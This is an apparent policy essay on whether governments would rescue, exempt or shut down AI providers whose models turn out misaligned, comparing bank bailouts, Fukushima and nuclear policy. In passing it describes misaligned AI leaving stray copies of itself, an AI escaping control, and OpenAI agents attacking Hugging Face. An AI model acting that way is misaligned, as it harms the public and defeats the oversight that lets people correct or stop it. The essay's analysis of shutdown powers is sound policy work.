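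Charity hazard can lead a developer to skip a worthwhile precaution. In a numerical example, an accident would cost 50, of which the developer would pay 20 and the government 30. A precaution costing 0.4 a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2 to 1 per cent. This would save 0.5 a year on average, which is more than the precaution costs. But the developer would save only 0.2, so it does without the precaution.

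The government could correct this by charging the developer for the risk. A fair premium would be 0.6 a year without the precaution and 0.3 with it. The precaution would then save the developer 0.3 in premiums and 0.2 in damages, which is more than it costs. A flat premium would not affect the decision, and Trout finds that the American schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents have charged essentially flat rates. Both schemes did lead companies to buy more private insurance, which he counts as a success.

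Much of the help Trout describes doesn't look like a bailout. The government may send emergency teams to contain an accident, pay relief to the victims, or give the company favourable loans and contracts to speed its recovery. Trout briefly examines the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and concludes that such charity was quite limited there. Even so, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services, whether or not they paid for them later.

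A team that finds and deletes stray copies of a misaligned model reduces the danger, but supporting the provider with a government contract can increase it, because the contract brings the system new users and makes more public services depend on it. The contract would also be easier to defend in public, since the government would be buying something useful rather than cleaning up after a company. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that AI companies were taking risks that the public and the wider economy also bore. Such contracts could shift more of that risk onto the public without anyone voting for a rescue.

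### The company's knowledge and foreign rivals

Bank supervisors rely partly on banks' own calculations of how risky their assets are. Officials in an AI emergency would depend even more on the provider, which knows where its models run and how long a replacement would take. If the provider's engineers say a replacement would take 18 months, an official without engineers of her own would struggle to prove that six would be enough.

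AI companies are already preparing for such a moment. Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that industry officials expected a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders thought it would come within six to 12 months. PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), a column on a conservative American site, quotes these findings. Axios added that executives knew Congress would not pass regulation at the time, but they wanted to shape the policies leaders would turn to after a first catastrophe.

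PJ Media also describes several companies working together on scenarios in which the public and Congress press the government to shut them down. This preparation is sensible, and officials will need a plan prepared in advance. But whoever writes the plan also chooses which services count as essential and what evidence would justify a halt. Governments could ask for the same plan from people with no stake in the answer, such as hospital managers or engineers at a rival developer.

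The column also gives other reasons why a shutdown would be impractical. People could still download open-weight models that are almost as powerful. Investors have put more than a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure, so a sudden stop could damage a fragile world economy. The United States would also fall behind China. These are one columnist's opinions about halting the whole industry. They are much weaker as arguments against withdrawing one faulty model, because the data centres could run other models in the meantime. Having other capable models available also makes the withdrawal easier for customers.

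Banks have benefited from the same fear of rivals. In 2007 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer released a report warning that the city could lose its lead in finance to London, partly because of heavier American regulation. Officials in London had a similar reason to keep their own rules light, since strict rules in either city could drive business to the other, however risky that business was.

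Fear of falling behind rivals is a weaker reason to keep a misaligned AI system running than to bail out a bank, because a powerful system helps a country compete only if it does what the country wants. Officials may not accept this while they are unsure whether the system is misaligned, partly because a rival's progress is easier to see than a hidden fault.

Shutdowns can also drive foreign customers away. Mukunda reports that in June 2026 France's domestic intelligence service moved to replace software from the American company Palantir. The French prime minister explained that a country could not rely on a partner capable of "turning off the access tap". He was referring to the order that had just cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Officials who worry about losing markets have another reason to hesitate, even when a shutdown is justified.

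An official who resists all these pressures may still have to wait for a judge. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, where the company's lawyers could argue for delay.

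### When the public turns against an industry

A disaster can also make officials more willing to shut companies down. Trout observes that the more likely a disaster is to bring harsh regulation, the less a developer can count on being rescued. According to Axios, a first case of serious real-world harm would turn an already wary public further against AI and its leaders.

Nuclear power shows how quickly this can happen. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Only months before, the German government had extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors. Although none of them had been in an accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the seven oldest offline within days, and by the summer parliament had voted to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

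An approaching election doesn't always encourage officials to delay. Merkel gave her order less than two weeks before an election in Baden-Württemberg, a state her party had governed for decades. The party lost power there anyway, to a coalition led by the Greens. In the earlier example, the official expected 5 in blame for stopping the system and 1 for continuing. After Fukushima, many German voters wanted the closures, so the blame for stopping could have fallen well below 1. Anyone who left an old reactor running risked blame for ignoring a warning.

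Japan at first went further. It did not let reactors restart after routine inspections, and by May 2012 none was running. The country burned more imported fuel and its people used less electricity. But the government feared summer power shortages in western Japan, so two reactors at Ohi restarted in July 2012, before new safety rules were ready.

The Japanese state also rescued the plant's owner, TEPCO. In 2012 it put 1 trillion yen into the company and took a majority of the voting rights. TEPCO supplied electricity to Tokyo and owed huge sums to the people who had lost their homes, so its bankruptcy would have hurt both the city and the people it owed. Fukushima Daiichi never reopened, and TEPCO's other nuclear plants produced no power for more than a decade. The state kept the company in business but left its reactors off, so the bailout and the backlash happened together. An administrator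 could likewise keep an AI provider in business and leave its misaligned model off.

Other countries reacted much less. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear plants, kept them running. Germany got less than a quarter from its plants and could do without them more easily. Dependence doesn't explain everything, since Japan had relied on nuclear power more than Germany had. But the comparison suggests that a backlash against AI would be more likely to close services where people had alternatives.

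American politicians have shown that they can act against AI companies too. On 23 July 2026, three days after OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu as wanting "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The government had already forced Fable 5 offline in June without waiting for Congress. That order is evidence that officials will sometimes stop an AI system, but it was politically easy because the model had been public for three days and the order was aimed at foreigners, who can't vote in American elections.

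### Companies that ask for limits

Continental's directors resisted even a change of lending policy in 1982, whereas the leading AI developers have publicly proposed restrictions on their own work. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November 2026 for mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

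Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulation and uses it for its own benefit. He argued that large developers could afford the fixed costs of such rules while small ones could not. If compliance cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03 per cent of its annual revenue, at the early 2026 rate. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would pay 20 per cent, and might give up or sell itself to a larger company.

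Mukunda's case against the OpenAI stake draws on the same theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. Mukunda adds that capture is far more likely when an industry has asked for the regulation, though he calls this a tendency rather than a law. This is a good reason to examine the developers' proposals line by line. It doesn't show that the rules would fail, because a rule can burden a company's competitors and still stop a dangerous model.

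Lawmakers could spare small companies by applying the rules only to developers above a certain size. That would leave a gap, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on how dangerous those models are, a question left open by both Sacks's objection and Amodei's proposal.

The developers may have another selfish motive besides hurting competitors. Trout compares them to nuclear operators, who share a reputation. One careless developer could cause a disaster that led governments to restrict all of them, so each has an interest in rules that bind the others. Some of the concern is probably sincere. Axios had reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new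 ones.

For a rescue, the timing of the proposed limits matters most. They would block a training run or a release before customers depend on the model, when few people outside the company would lose anything. The proposals, as reported, don't include a power to withdraw a model that hospitals and businesses have used for a year. If Congress adopted them, officials would less often have to decide whether to withdraw a model already in use. But some faults would still be discovered only after customers had come to depend on the model, and the pressure to keep the service going would then be as strong as before.

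### What officials are likely to do

A direct payment is the most conspicuous way to rescue a company. In 2008 it took two votes in the House, and opponents could use either vote against a member at the next election. Leaving a dangerous AI system running needs no vote and often no formal decision, much as regulators could simply let insolvent savings and loans stay open. The evidence from banks is therefore a stronger reason to expect governments to delay acting against a dangerous AI provider than to expect them to pay to rescue it.

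If officials order a halt, they will probably exempt the customers who complain most convincingly. In June 2026 trusted organisations got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable. Japan made an exception for the reactors at Ohi when a summer without them looked too hard. Each exception can be reasonable, but together they may undo most of the halt. If hospitals accounted for 15 per cent of a model's use, banks for 20 per cent and government agencies for 25 per cent, exempting all three would keep 60 per cent of the use going. A misaligned system could also do a great deal of damage in these institutions, since people depend on them for their health, money and security.

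Public money would probably come later, when the provider could no longer pay its suppliers. A contract or a guaranteed loan would be easier to defend than a gift. A provider that stayed profitable might never need public money. In that case, someone watching only for a bailout bill in Congress could miss the rescue, because the signs would be an open-ended review, a growing list of exempt customers and a deadline that officials had postponed more than once.

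This forecast would look doubtful if a government learned of a fault in a model that millions of people had relied on for a year and withdrew the model within days, before any visible disaster. A fast closure after a disaster would be less surprising, especially in a country whose hospitals and businesses had another system ready to use.
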